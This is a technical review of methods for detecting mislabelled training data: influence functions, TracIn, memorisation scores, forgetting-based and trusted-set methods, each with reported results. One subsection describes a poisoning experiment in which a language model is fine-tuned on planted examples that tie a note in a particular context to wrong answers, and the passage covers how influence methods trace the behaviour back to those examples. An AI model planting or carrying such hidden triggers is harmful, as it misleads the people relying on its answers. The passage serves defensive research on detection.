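The choice of layers matters as much as the division. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to the classification layer alone, its mean AUROC over the 11 ViT-S settings fell from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 at the end of training. When they used the last four blocks, the mean AUROC was still 0.958 at the end of training.

Their explanation is that fitting changes the final feature vectors more than the values inside earlier layers. To predict "dog" for a mislabelled cat, the network moves the cat's features towards those of dogs. In the final models, the closest other class in feature space was the true class for at most 8% of the wrong labels, while the label-swap method proposed the true class for 39–93%, depending on the setting.

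Any detector that relies on the last layer, including leverage computed within each recorded class, can miss a wrong label that the model has fitted, because the mislabelled example no longer looks unusual among examples with the same label. Using features from a network that never trained on the noisy labels avoids this problem.

### Text classifiers

The signal was much weaker in language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on each of four text datasets, and Qwen3-1.7B on one of them. Between 38% and 40% of the labels were wrong. Human annotators made the errors in one dataset, a collection of news articles, and the errors in the other three were random.

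| Score | Mean AUROC on text |
|---|---|
| Self-influence, final model | 0.556 |
| Gradient norm, final model | 0.557 |
| Loss, final model | 0.564 |
| Label-swap score, final model | 0.723 |
| TracIn, saved checkpoints | 0.760 |

Self-influence was barely better than chance on average, and worse than chance (0.474) with DeBERTa on the news articles. TracIn reached 0.841 in that same setting, so the wrong labels had been easy to distinguish at some earlier point in training.

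The label-swap score was again the best of the final-model scores in every setting, but it missed most of the errors when used as a cut-off. With RoBERTa on the news articles, it flagged only about 2% of the wrong labels.

Two of the datasets have only two classes, which puts the method at a disadvantage. With two classes, changing the label only reverses and rescales the gradient. Step 2 removes both changes, so the second gradient pattern is identical to the first and the method can use only the first margin. Its AUROC averaged 0.68 in the four two-class settings and 0.76 in the other five, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

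Three of the five RoBERTa runs on one of the two-class datasets, made up of pairs of questions, failed to fit the wrong labels, which also provided an accidental test of the effect of fitting. The label-swap method flagged between 34% and 47% of the examples in three runs, close to the true error rate of 39%, and 2% and 4% in the other two. The three runs with the higher rates are almost certainly the ones that had not fitted the errors.

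### A score that needs no trained model

Another way to avoid the effect of fitting is to compute a score without training a network. Ki, Choi and Chung (2023), in *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model*, introduced the complexity-gap score, or CG-score, which uses only the inputs and labels. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, it starts from

y′K⁻¹y

where K holds the similarity of every pair of inputs, with a formula taken from the theory of very wide two-layer networks. This quantity is large when similar inputs have different labels. An example's CG-score is the amount by which it falls when that example is removed.

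The score has a close connection to the residuals introduced earlier. It equals

*r*ᵢ²*d*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the leave-one-out residual of a kernel regression without a penalty, and *d*ᵢ is the example's diagonal entry in K⁻¹. Such a regression reproduces every label exactly, so its ordinary residuals are all zero and so is every self-influence score. The leave-one-out residual stays informative. Multiplying its square by *d*ᵢ allows for how well the other examples determine the prediction, much as the standardised residual does for a line.

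Ki and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in two image collections and compared the CG-score with TracIn's self-influence. TracIn found more of the wrong labels in CIFAR-100, while the CG-score did better on Fashion-MNIST, a simpler collection of clothing pictures.

They suggest that TracIn started too late on the simpler data. Its first checkpoint came after 20 epochs, when the network may already have memorised some of the wrong labels. This is consistent with the evidence from fitted models, but the difference could also arise because the CG-score works better on simple pictures, where similar pixels usually mean the same class. One part of the score was positive for 98% of the wrong labels and 7% of the right ones in Fashion-MNIST, compared with 71% and 21% in CIFAR-10. Adding a TracIn checkpoint from the first few epochs would have distinguished between the two explanations.

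### When to compute the score

An early checkpoint is usually the best place to start, provided that the model has learned the classes. Li and colleagues found that the label-swap method flagged 9% of the examples in a clean copy of CIFAR-100 after two epochs, about the same share as the model still misclassified, and 1% after 40 epochs. On Food-101, a set of photos of 101 dishes, with random errors in 40% of the labels, it flagged more than half of the examples after two epochs, and about a quarter of those flags were false alarms. At that point the model predicted fewer than half of its training labels, which is why many correct labels still looked wrong.

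Some other detectors also depend on timing. *LiLAW* (2025) compared several detectors after three and ten epochs on CIFAR-100 with 50% random label errors. The AUROC of Data-IQ fell from 0.936 to 0.835. AUM, which averages the model's preference for the recorded label over training, hardly changed, going from 0.968 to 0.964. DataMaps rose from 0.500, which is chance level, to 0.699, because it follows changes in the predictions and needs enough epochs to compare.

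Loss and self-influence miss some wrong labels even at an early checkpoint. *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies mislabelled pictures whose wrong labels a network learns to predict within the first epochs, such as a picture labelled "ship" that shows an aeroplane against the sea. In CIFAR-10, 54% of these pictures lay closer to the centre of the wrong class than to that of the true one, compared with 5% of the other mislabelled pictures. Their π is already high at an early checkpoint, so their loss and self-influence are low.

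The wrong labels that a network learns earliest are also the most damaging. Yuan and colleagues divided 20,000 mislabelled pictures into five groups by how early a network learned them, then trained new networks on each group combined with the same 30,000 correctly labelled pictures. The group learned earliest reduced the new networks' accuracy the most.

Their remedy is to recheck the early-learned examples with a later checkpoint, from about when the network begins to overfit. By then the network may have learned enough to recognise the aeroplane. The method removes an example if its recorded label now has a high loss, the network confidently predicts another class, and small changes to the picture barely affect the loss. Waiting also helped in one of Li and colleagues' tests, where the wrong labels named related species. The AUROC of the label-swap score rose from 0.756 after two epochs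 to 0.854 after ten.

Accuracy on the recorded training labels is a useful warning for someone who receives only a finished model. If it is close to 100% and some labels are likely to be wrong, the model has probably fitted most of the wrong ones, and low self-influence is then poor evidence that a label is right. Someone who also has the training data and enough computing time can get predictions from models that never saw the label in question. Confident learning, the method behind Cleanlab, divides the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. In Li and colleagues' comparison on ViT-S, it had a mean AUROC of 0.969, against 0.958 for the label-swap score, a difference that could be due to chance. It required training four more models, which took about 23 minutes on the CIFAR data, while the label-swap score took 14 seconds for 5,000 examples.

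## Wrong labels that support one another, and checks against trusted examples

Self-influence finds wrong labels that other training examples do not support, so it can miss a mistake that many similar examples share. Confident learning can miss these mistakes too, because a model trained without an example's label may have learned the same mistake from other examples.

### Ten copies of one photograph

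Suppose a dataset contains ten copies of a photograph of a cat, with "cat" recorded as 0 and "dog" as 1. A least-squares model has a feature that only these copies share. Its prediction for them is then the average of their ten labels, and each copy has a leverage of 1/10. Self-influence, the squared residual times the leverage, depends on how many copies have the wrong label:

| Copies labelled "dog" | Prediction | Self-influence of each wrong label | Self-influence of each right label |
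|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | – |

If one of ten copies of an example has a wrong label, it scores 81 times as high as each correctly labelled copy. If nine have wrong labels, the ratio reverses, and the only correct copy looks like the mistake. If all ten have wrong labels, every score is zero.

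The formula is accurate here, so a better approximation to the inverse Hessian would not help. If all ten copies are labelled "dog", a model trained without one of them still predicts "dog" from the other nine, so the exact effect of deleting it is also zero.

A less flexible model might do better. If no feature separated the copies from other cats, the correct labels of those cats would pull the prediction back towards 0. The result depends on which examples the model treats as alike and whether most of them have the right label.

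### Confused classes, faulty rules and biased annotators

Wrong labels that agree with one another can weaken the score even when correct labels outnumber them. Suppose 40% of the cats in a ten-class collection have wrong labels, and the model has learned how often each label occurs among cats. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the model gives each of those classes a probability of about 0.04 and "cat" 0.6. The factor (1 − π)² in self-influence, where π is the probability of the recorded label, is then 5.7 times as large for a wrong label as for a right one. If all the wrong labels are "dog", the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.4 and "cat" 0.6, and the factor is only 2.25 times as large. If more than half of the cats are labelled "dog", the correctly labelled cats score higher than the mislabelled ones.

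In the tests of the label-swap score, TracIn's AUROC was 0.909 on CIFAR-10 and 0.709 on CIFAR-100 when the planted errors gave all mislabelled examples from a class the same wrong label.

Automatic labelling rules can create small regions of the data where nearly every label is wrong. A rule that marks every message containing "free" as spam will mislabel every invitation to meet on a free afternoon. Such errors may make up 3% of the dataset, but self-influence depends on the error rate among messages of that kind, which is 100%.

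The same applies to an annotator who misjudges one group of patients. If a radiologist misses a disease in a fifth of the group's positive scans, the correct labels are still the majority and the errors can stand out, but at four-fifths the few correct diagnoses look suspicious instead. This reversal happens only if the model can distinguish the group's scans from others. Otherwise it pools them with scans that other radiologists labelled correctly.

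### Random errors and rule errors on 19 datasets

George and colleagues compared ten detectors, including self-influence, TracIn, plain loss and representer values, on ten text and nine tabular datasets. They used label errors from automatic rules and, separately, random ones. The rules mislabelled between 3% and 50% of the examples they covered.

Representer values come from an identity for a network's last layer. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus λ times the sum of squared parameters. At the minimum, the gradients of these two terms cancel, so the layer's outputs for a feature vector a are

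Σαᵢ(aᵢ′a), with αᵢ = (yᵢ − qᵢ)/(2λ*n*)

where yᵢ − qᵢ is the difference between an example's recorded label and its predicted probabilities. Each training example contributes its error times its similarity to the new input. Its contribution to its own output for the recorded class is (1 − π)|a|²/(2λ*n*). This has one factor of the error where self-influence has two, and the length of the feature vector in place of its leverage. It also falls to zero when mislabelled copies support one another, because π approaches 1.

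The benchmark's base models were gradient-boosted trees and a linear model with kernel features. In one test, the researchers corrected the 10% of labels that each detector trusted least, retrained a model and measured its loss on new data. On most datasets this worked better than correcting a random 10%. The most consistent detector was AGRA, which compares an example's gradient with the average gradient of a batch that excludes it.

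George and colleagues found no clear winner among the detectors they compared, because the results largely overlapped. They describe several as promising and rate one as poor, a detector that counts how often a model forgets an example. Self-influence and representer values did not stand out. Detectors usually worked better with linear base models than with boosted trees, and they worked better on datasets where their base model predicted well.

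Removing suspect examples usually helped less with rule errors than with random ones. George and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the errors that a learning algorithm cannot distinguish from patterns in the data. The number of errors may also explain part of the difference. In the 15 two-class datasets, their 30% random noise mislabelled only about 15% of examples, while the rules mislabelled 21% on average. Matching the rate of random errors to the rate of rule errors in each dataset would have separated the two effects.

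The benchmark also shows how shared errors can affect the choice of a cut-off. The researchers chose how many examples to remove by testing the retrained model on a separate set of validation examples. Removal usually improved the model when the validation labels were clean. When those labels came from the same rules as the training labels, removal brought no improvement. Removing nothing usually appeared best, because a model that had learned the rules' mistakes scored well against labels with the same mistakes.

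### Influence on trusted examples

A trusted set is a small set of examples whose labels someone has verified. Instead of measuring an example's influence on its own loss, an analyst can measure its influence on the loss for the trusted set. The estimated effect of removing training example *i* on the loss for trusted example *t* is

gₜ′H⁻¹gᵢ

where gₜ and gᵢ are the gradients of the two losses and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. A negative value means that removing the training example would lower the trusted loss, so its label is suspect.

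In the earlier example, nine of the ten copies were labelled "dog". Suppose we also have a trusted copy, labelled "cat", that is not used in training. Removing a mislabelled copy lowers the loss on the trusted copy by about 0.009, and removing the correctly labelled one raises it by about 0.081. Both changes are in the right direction, even though the errors outnumber the correct label nine to one. If all ten labels are wrong, the score is still zero, because the model fits every label exactly, which makes each example's error, and therefore its training gradient, zero. A classifier trained with cross-entropy never fits the labels exactly, so a faint signal would remain.

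The trusted set must also contain examples similar to the mislabelled one. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) found in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* that a mislabelled example mainly harms the model's predictions on correctly labelled examples of its true class. Its effect on other classes is small and about as likely to be positive as negative, so averaging its influence over the whole trusted set adds noise. They instead average the influence within each trusted class and keep the most harmful average.

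They tested this on language data with randomly changed labels. Varying the number of trusted examples per class from 10 to 1,000 made no consistent difference, perhaps because correct examples of the same class have gradients in almost the same direction. The quality of the trusted examples mattered more. When the researchers replaced the trusted set with a random part of the noisy training data, the ordinary method's precision was 75% in the top 5% of the ranking but only 34% in the top 20%. The class-based version's precision was 74% in the top 5% and 64% in the top 20%. Random errors leave most labels in each class correct, so this robustness may not extend to a class in which most labels are wrong.

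### Loss, logit or margin

To calculate influence on the trusted set, the analyst must choose which quantity to measure there. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues compared three: the loss, the target logit (the network's output for the verified class), and the margin (the target logit minus the highest output for any other class).

They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with random errors in 20% of the labels, and kept 5,000 other images, 500 per class, as the trusted set. GradSim multiplies the training and trusted gradients in the final model, TracIn adds up such products over checkpoints, and LiSSA includes an estimate of the inverse Hessian. The results were averages over three training runs:

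| Method | Measured on the trusted set | AUROC | Average precision | Precision in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | Loss | 0.653 | 0.401 | 51% |
| GradSim | Target logit | 0.598 | 0.345 | 39% |
| GradSim | Margin | 0.638 | 0.402 | 51% |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.501 | 0.349 | 54% |
| TracIn | Target logit | 0.716 | 0.602 | 83% |
| TracIn | Margin | 0.604 | 0.468 | 70% |
| LiSSA | Loss | 0.759 | 0.535 | 65% |
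| LiSSA | Target logit | 0.642 | 0.421 | 49% |
| LiSSA | Margin | 0.742 | 0.587 | 78% |

Replacing the loss with the target logit raised TracIn's AUROC from chance level to 0.716 but lowered LiSSA's from 0.759 to 0.642. The best combination also depends on how much of the ranking an inspector will read. LiSSA with the loss had the highest AUROC, while TracIn with the logit had the highest average precision and the most wrong labels in the top 10%. TracIn with the loss did no better than chance over the whole ranking, yet more than half of the examples in its top 10% had wrong labels, so many other wrong labels must have ranked near the bottom.

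TracIn may have gained because the gradient of the logit, unlike that of the loss, does not shrink for trusted images that the network already classifies confidently. Every trusted image therefore contributes to the average, whereas with the loss gradient a few difficult images dominate it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GradSim should then have gained as well, but its AUROC fell.

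TracIn also worked better with the logit at five error rates from 5% to 40%, and on three other networks. LiSSA was less reliable. On a MobileNetV2, its best average precision was 0.237, barely above the 0.198 of a random ranking.

Li and colleagues then removed the top 10% of each ranking and retrained the network. Accuracy on new images rose by 3.2 percentage points for TracIn with the logit and 1.1 with the loss, and by 2.2 points for LiSSA with the margin and 1.4 with the loss. Removing a random 10% lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Removing only the top 1% lowered accuracy for every method, even when more than 99% of the removed labels were wrong. Removing a random 1% lowered it by 2.6 points, more than removing a random 10%, so differences of a point or two may reflect variation between training runs.

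These detection results are modest for a method that uses 5,000 verified labels. At the same error rate, self-influence did better in a pretrained vision transformer without any verified labels, although the networks differ. Self-influence also did better than influence on validation data in the Diff-In experiments, so a trusted set may add little when errors are random. Li and colleagues did not include self-influence or plain loss in this comparison. They did test a score that, like representer values, multiplies an image's similarity to the trusted images by the image's training error. That score had an AUROC of 0.628.

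### Errors that teach a pattern

In another experiment, closer to the case of the mislabelled copies, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions. Of these, 500 had a particular kind of note in a particular context, together with a wrong answer. Another 500 had the same kind of note in a harmless context and a correct answer. The 500 wrong answers supported one another, and the model learned the pattern. It gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of new questions with the note and context, and answered about 94% of the other new questions correctly.

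Ranking by gradient norm, which gives the same order as self-influence without the inverse Hessian, had an average precision of 0.115, compared with 0.105 for a random ranking. TracIn reached 0.872 when the researchers measured influence on the model's output for the planted answer, using new questions that contained the note and context. After they removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model, it gave the planted answer only 5% of the time. Removing the 500 planted examples had the same effect.

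This is strong evidence that influence on other examples can reveal errors that self-influence misses, though the result varied by model and method. The same version of TracIn scored 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B but 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, and three other gradient methods scored near 0.2 on Qwen.

The researchers also knew which behaviour to look for. TracIn's average precision fell to 0.308 when they measured the output for the planted answer on questions without the note, and to 0.061, below chance, when they kept the note but measured the output for the correct answer. An analyst who has noticed a strange behaviour can trace it to the responsible examples with TracIn, but one who only suspects that some labels are wrong may not know what to measure.

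The behaviour being measured also determines which kind of error ranks highest. In a related test, some training examples had a wrong answer and others had a correct answer with an unrelated explanation. Measuring the output for the answer found the wrong answers with average precision between 0.64 and 0.94, depending on the method, while measuring the loss on the explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13. Measuring the loss on the explanation was better at finding the unrelated explanations.

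### Tuning the model on trusted labels

Trusted examples can also change the model before the analyst computes a score. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, start with a network trained on noisy labels and train it for another 1,000 steps on a clean validation set. They use an optimiser that seeks a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the validation loss. Each training example then gets the score

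g′H⁻¹g

where g is its gradient in the tuned model and H is the Hessian of the validation loss, approximated by its diagonal. The formula is that of self-influence, but the model and the curvature come from the trusted data.

They tested the method on the human errors in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N with a ResNet-34. Except for GEX, the rival methods in this table measured influence on the validation set:

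| Method | CIFAR-10N, fewest errors | CIFAR-10N, most errors | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 0.597 | 0.658 | 0.575 |
| TracIn | 0.539 | 0.657 | 0.561 |
| DataInf | 0.585 | 0.555 | 0.537 |
| GEX | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.902 |
| Ordinary tuning on clean labels | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.898 |
| Tuning towards a flat minimum | 0.961 | 0.965 | 0.908 |

Flatness accounts for only about 0.01 of the AUROC. Most of the improvement probably comes from the extra training on clean labels, which undoes some of the network's fit to the wrong ones. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" then gets a large gradient again, because the model has gone back to predicting "cat". In this test, GEX, the best of the rival methods, also used copies of the network tuned on the validation set.

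The paper's theory explains less about why the method works than its experiments do. Its theorem limits how often an estimate gets the sign of an example's influence wrong, with a tighter limit when the validation loss is low and flat. But the final score is never negative, so its sign cannot separate helpful examples from harmful ones. An ablation, in which the researchers swapped parts of the method for standard ones, also suggests that the theorem does not fully explain the results. In the tuned model, the standard estimate of influence on the validation set had an AUROC of 0.415, worse than chance. Replacing its estimate of the change in validation loss with one that uses second derivatives, which makes the score non-negative, raised the AUROC to 0.959.

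Ye and colleagues do not report a ranking by the tuned model's plain loss, which would show whether the gradients and curvature add anything. Without any trusted labels, plain loss at an early checkpoint did slightly better on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, although the network was pretrained.

### One class with all the errors

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested influence as a way to detect label errors that affect only one class. They kept the 4s and 9s from MNIST, relabelled a random 20% of the 9s as 4s and trained a small network. They then averaged each training image's influence over the test images that the network misclassified. Those test images had verified labels and served as the trusted set.

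A fixed cut-off flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and 0.4% of the others. About 1,190 of the 11,791 images had wrong labels, so the precision was about 96%.

The method separated the errors much less clearly on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, to negative. Mislabelled X-rays tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled ones had high scores too. For one misclassified X-ray in the paper, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels, which is too few to rule out chance. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned the complex images fully, and that using the Hessian of only the last layer may have made the scores less reliable.

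Both experiments test an easier case than the mislabelled copies. Four-fifths of the labels in the affected class were still right, and the errors were random within that class, so most images similar to a mislabelled one had correct labels. A harder test would mislabel most members of a recognisable subgroup, such as patients from one hospital.

### The price of a trusted set

Verifying labels takes time, and George and colleagues ask why anyone with verified labels should use them only to tune a detector when they could also help train the final model. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 5,000 trusted images, a tenth of the original training set. That is enough to train a simple classifier on features from a pretrained network and flag every example whose label it contradicts. Neither that experiment nor the one with flat minima includes such a classifier as a comparison.

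The verification must also be independent of the original mistakes. If the same radiologist labels both the training scans and the trusted ones, the same mistakes will appear in each set, and comparing them won't reveal the errors. For a subgroup with systematic errors, a few examples checked by a different expert may be more useful than thousands from the rest of the data.

Choosing between loss, logit and margin is harder in practice than in these experiments, where the researchers knew which labels were wrong and could see which choice worked best. An analyst with real data could flip some known labels and see which choice finds them. But if the flips are random, the test favours the choice that works best on random errors, which may not be the best for errors that follow a pattern.

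## Rare but correct examples, and what removal does

Self-influence misses wrong labels that support one another. It can also rank a correctly labelled example too high if few other training examples resemble it. How often this happens determines whether deleting the top-ranked examples is safe.

### The memorisation score

Vitaly Feldman proposed a way to measure how far a model's prediction for an example depends on having trained on it, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). The memorisation score of an example is

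P(trained with it) − P(trained without it)

Each term is the probability that a newly trained model predicts the example's recorded label. The prediction can vary between training runs because training involves randomness, such as in the starting parameters. If models predict the label 95% of the time when trained with the example and 5% of the time when trained without it, the score is 0.9.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) also calls this quantity self-influence. It is a deletion effect, measured in accuracy instead of loss and averaged over training runs. Unlike g′H⁻¹g, it does not shrink when a network fits a wrong label. A fitted network predicts nearly all its training labels, so the first term is close to 1 and the score is roughly one minus the second.

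Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, estimated memorisation with influence functions. They calculated how fast π, the probability of the recorded label, falls as the example loses weight. Because the loss is −log π, the gradient of π is −π times the gradient of the loss, and their score works out as

π · g′H⁻¹g

Self-influence contains the factor (1 − π)², and this score multiplies it by π, which changes the ranking. The product π(1 − π)² is 0.125 when π is 0.5 but only 0.045 when π is 0.05. A wrong label to which the model still gives a low probability therefore gets a low score, which makes sense because the model has not memorised it.

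Three invented photographs show why a high memorisation score is ambiguous:

| Photograph | Predicts the label after training on it | Predicts the label otherwise | Memorisation score | Effect on similar new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog, labelled "dog" | 99% | 98% | 0.01 | None |
| The only hairless dog, labelled "dog" | 95% | 10% | 0.85 | More correct predictions |
| Ordinary cat, labelled "dog" | 95% | 2% | 0.93 | None, or a few more errors |

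The last two scores are nearly the same, but only the hairless dog helps the model with new data.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman's explanation for why networks memorise starts from the observation that many datasets have a long tail of subtypes that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the data.

Suppose a source of photographs includes 5,000 rare subtypes, each making up one in 50,000 photographs. A training set of 50,000 photographs then contains one example of each subtype on average. By chance, about 1,840 subtypes appear exactly once, another 1,840 do not appear, and the rest appear at least twice. If the model can recognise a rare subtype only after fitting an example of it, discarding the 1,840 lone examples lowers accuracy on new data by 3.7 percentage points.

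A learning algorithm cannot distinguish these lone examples from outliers or from wrong labels on isolated inputs, because in each case no other example supports the label. It has to fit them all to get close to the best possible accuracy. Fitting the outliers and wrong labels usually adds little error, since few new inputs resemble them.

The argument assumes that subtypes are so distinct that learning about one does not help with another, and that most labels are correct. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that memorising errors may make a model worse when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how well the theory's settings represent typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare features can also help when they appear in new combinations.

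However, most randomly flipped labels are on ordinary inputs, where many similar examples contradict them, whereas nothing contradicts the label on the hairless dog. The memorisation score does not use this difference.

### What happens without the memorised examples

On a dataset of 50,000 examples, leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

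On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. If 1.5% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, fewer than one in 20 of these examples can be mislabelled. Correctly labelled examples therefore score high quite often, at least on a dataset as varied as this. Wrong labels may still be more common near the top of the ranking. The researchers inspected high-scoring examples and found a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images.

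Removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing a random 32%. Any benefit from removing the wrong labels did not make up for the loss of useful examples.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which training on one memorised example raised accuracy on one test example of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss was on the 888 test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

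This is good evidence that single examples can matter, but they would matter less for new data. The strongest pairs, with effects above 40 points, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which a new collection would not contain. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those were similar-looking images from different series.

As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also took the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Just 38 examples then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The features already placed memorised examples near others with the same label. A score that uses only the last layer of a fitted network can therefore miss rare examples as well as wrong labels.

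The pattern also holds for text. Zheng and Jiang ranked the training sentences of SST-2, a collection of film reviews, by their influence-function score. In the top tenth, an average of 36% of the phrases in negative reviews were positive, compared with 23% across all negative reviews. One of these reviews called a film a "monumental achievement" in inept filmmaking. The wording is unusual for a negative review, but the label is correct. Removing the top 30% of the ranking lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The extra factor of π may have kept some wrong labels out of the top of this ranking, so ordinary self-influence could put a different mix of mislabelled and correctly labelled examples there.

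*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suppressed memorisation instead of removing data. It trained a vision transformer on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few examples, with and without a penalty that discourages memorising. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training examples. Accuracy on larger classes rose only in some cases. This fits the long-tail argument, although a penalty strong enough to stop memorisation may also interfere with other learning, and a rare class is not quite the same as a rare subtype within a common class.

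### Telling rare examples from wrong labels

Some correct examples look wrong because the model is unsuitable. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) compares this to fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve, where removing outliers hardly improves the fit. The remedy in that case is a better model. Recognising genuine exceptions requires other evidence.

Influence on other examples may help separate useful rare examples from useless ones. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, useful and useless examples from the tail both have high self-influence but differ in their largest influence on any test example. A correctly labelled hairless dog should help a model classify another hairless dog, while a mislabelled cat should not help with any test example. This comparison requires a correctly labelled test example of the same rare subtype, which may not exist.

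**Second-split forgetting** uses further training instead. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, divide the data at random into two halves:

1. Train a network on the first half until it predicts every label there.
2. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
3. For each example in the first half, record the epoch after which the network never predicts its label again. An early epoch is a sign of a wrong label.

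The second half contains many ordinary cats, and training on them moves the prediction for a cat labelled "dog" back towards "cat". If the second half contains no hairless dogs, training on it does little to change the prediction for the hairless dog in the first half. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with more parameters than examples. At an intermediate stage, the model has forgotten the wrong label but still predicts the rare example's label correctly. If training continues forever, it forgets both.

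They tested forgetting time on image collections with 10% of the labels flipped at random, and compared it with measures from the first round of training:

| Measure (AUROC) | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How late the network learns the label | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Accuracy on the label, over the first round | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Confidence in the label, over the first round | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
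| How early the network forgets the label | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

On CIFAR-100, averaging the network's accuracy over the first round worked better than forgetting time alone. Combining the two measures worked best in all three cases, which suggests that the two rounds provide different information.

To test rare examples, the researchers built 20 classes of five subclasses each, with 32 to 500 images per subclass. The network took longer to learn images from small subclasses, but did not forget them much sooner than others. Deleting the examples it learned last reduced accuracy more than random deletion did, while deleting those it forgot first improved accuracy when some labels were wrong.

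These results support the method, but the test of rarity was mild. Splitting 32 images in two leaves about 16 in each half, so training on the second half continued to reinforce the rare subclasses. A lone example would have no similar images in the other half to reinforce it. In another of the paper's experiments, on horses and aeroplanes, the first images forgotten included aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, so being unusual was enough for the network to forget them quickly.

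The method is also sensitive to the learning rate in the second round, since the network forgets nothing if the rate is very low and everything if it is very high. Systematic label noise should also be a problem, because the second half of the data would contain the same mistakes as the first and reinforce them.

**Extra variations** of an image can also help separate atypical examples from mislabelled ones. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) argues that more information helps a model learn an atypical example but cannot make a wrong label fit its input. The researchers built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20% atypical examples and 20% shuffled labels. In ordinary training, the network gave both groups similarly low probabilities, and by the end they were indistinguishable. When the researchers added random flips and crops of the images, the atypical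 examples rose in the ranking by probability, while most mislabelled ones stayed at the bottom. Adding variations only for the 20% of examples with the lowest probabilities separated the groups best.

In one of their two designs, however, the "atypical" images were ordinary photographs that appeared once while others appeared twice. Flipping and cropping can make up for a missing copy, but flipping a photograph of a hairless dog adds little information about other hairless dogs. The other design used images that earlier work had scored as inconsistent with the rest. This is more realistic, but some of those images could already have been mislabelled.

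Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often its predictions are right, can partly remedy the problem for rare classes. Models tend to be underconfident about these classes, which makes their labels look wrong. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, give an example with two classes, one holding 10% of the data, and five wrong labels in each. Before calibration, the ten examples that the detector ranked as most likely to be mislabelled all came from the small class. After calibration, the ten included examples from both classes. But calibration mostly preserves the order of examples within a class, so it should do little for a rare subtype of a common class.

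### Errors that nobody planted

Most of these tests use planted errors, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* includes a small test on the original MNIST labels. The researchers computed self-influence for a simple network and judged 16 of the 20 highest-scoring images to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous, including two 3s that resembled malformed 8s and a barely legible 2.

Sixteen out of 20 is far above what random inspection would find, but the figure combines wrong labels with ambiguous ones, and the judges knew the images had scored high. They did not look at the 20 images with the highest loss, so the test does not show that self-influence was necessary. MNIST is also an easy case. Feldman and Zhang found much less memorisation there than in CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, because the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

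Language data gave a very different result. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, studied self-influence on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Experts had already checked 205 of the examples. None of the mislabelled ones ranked in the top 20% by self-influence, and most of them ranked in the middle or near the bottom.

The sample is small, and ten randomly placed errors would all fall outside the top fifth about one time in nine. Still, it provides no evidence that self-influence finds the natural errors in this dataset. Mistakes that support one another would explain the result.

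Planted errors, by contrast, mostly ranked just below the top fifth. After the researchers shuffled 10% of the labels, 29% of the affected examples ranked in the top fifth and 94% in the top 30%. About two-thirds of the examples in the third tenth of the ranking must therefore have had shuffled labels, compared with about 15% in the top fifth. Bejan and colleagues suggest that other kinds of outlier occupied the highest ranks. Deleting the top fifth would have removed almost six other examples for every planted error.

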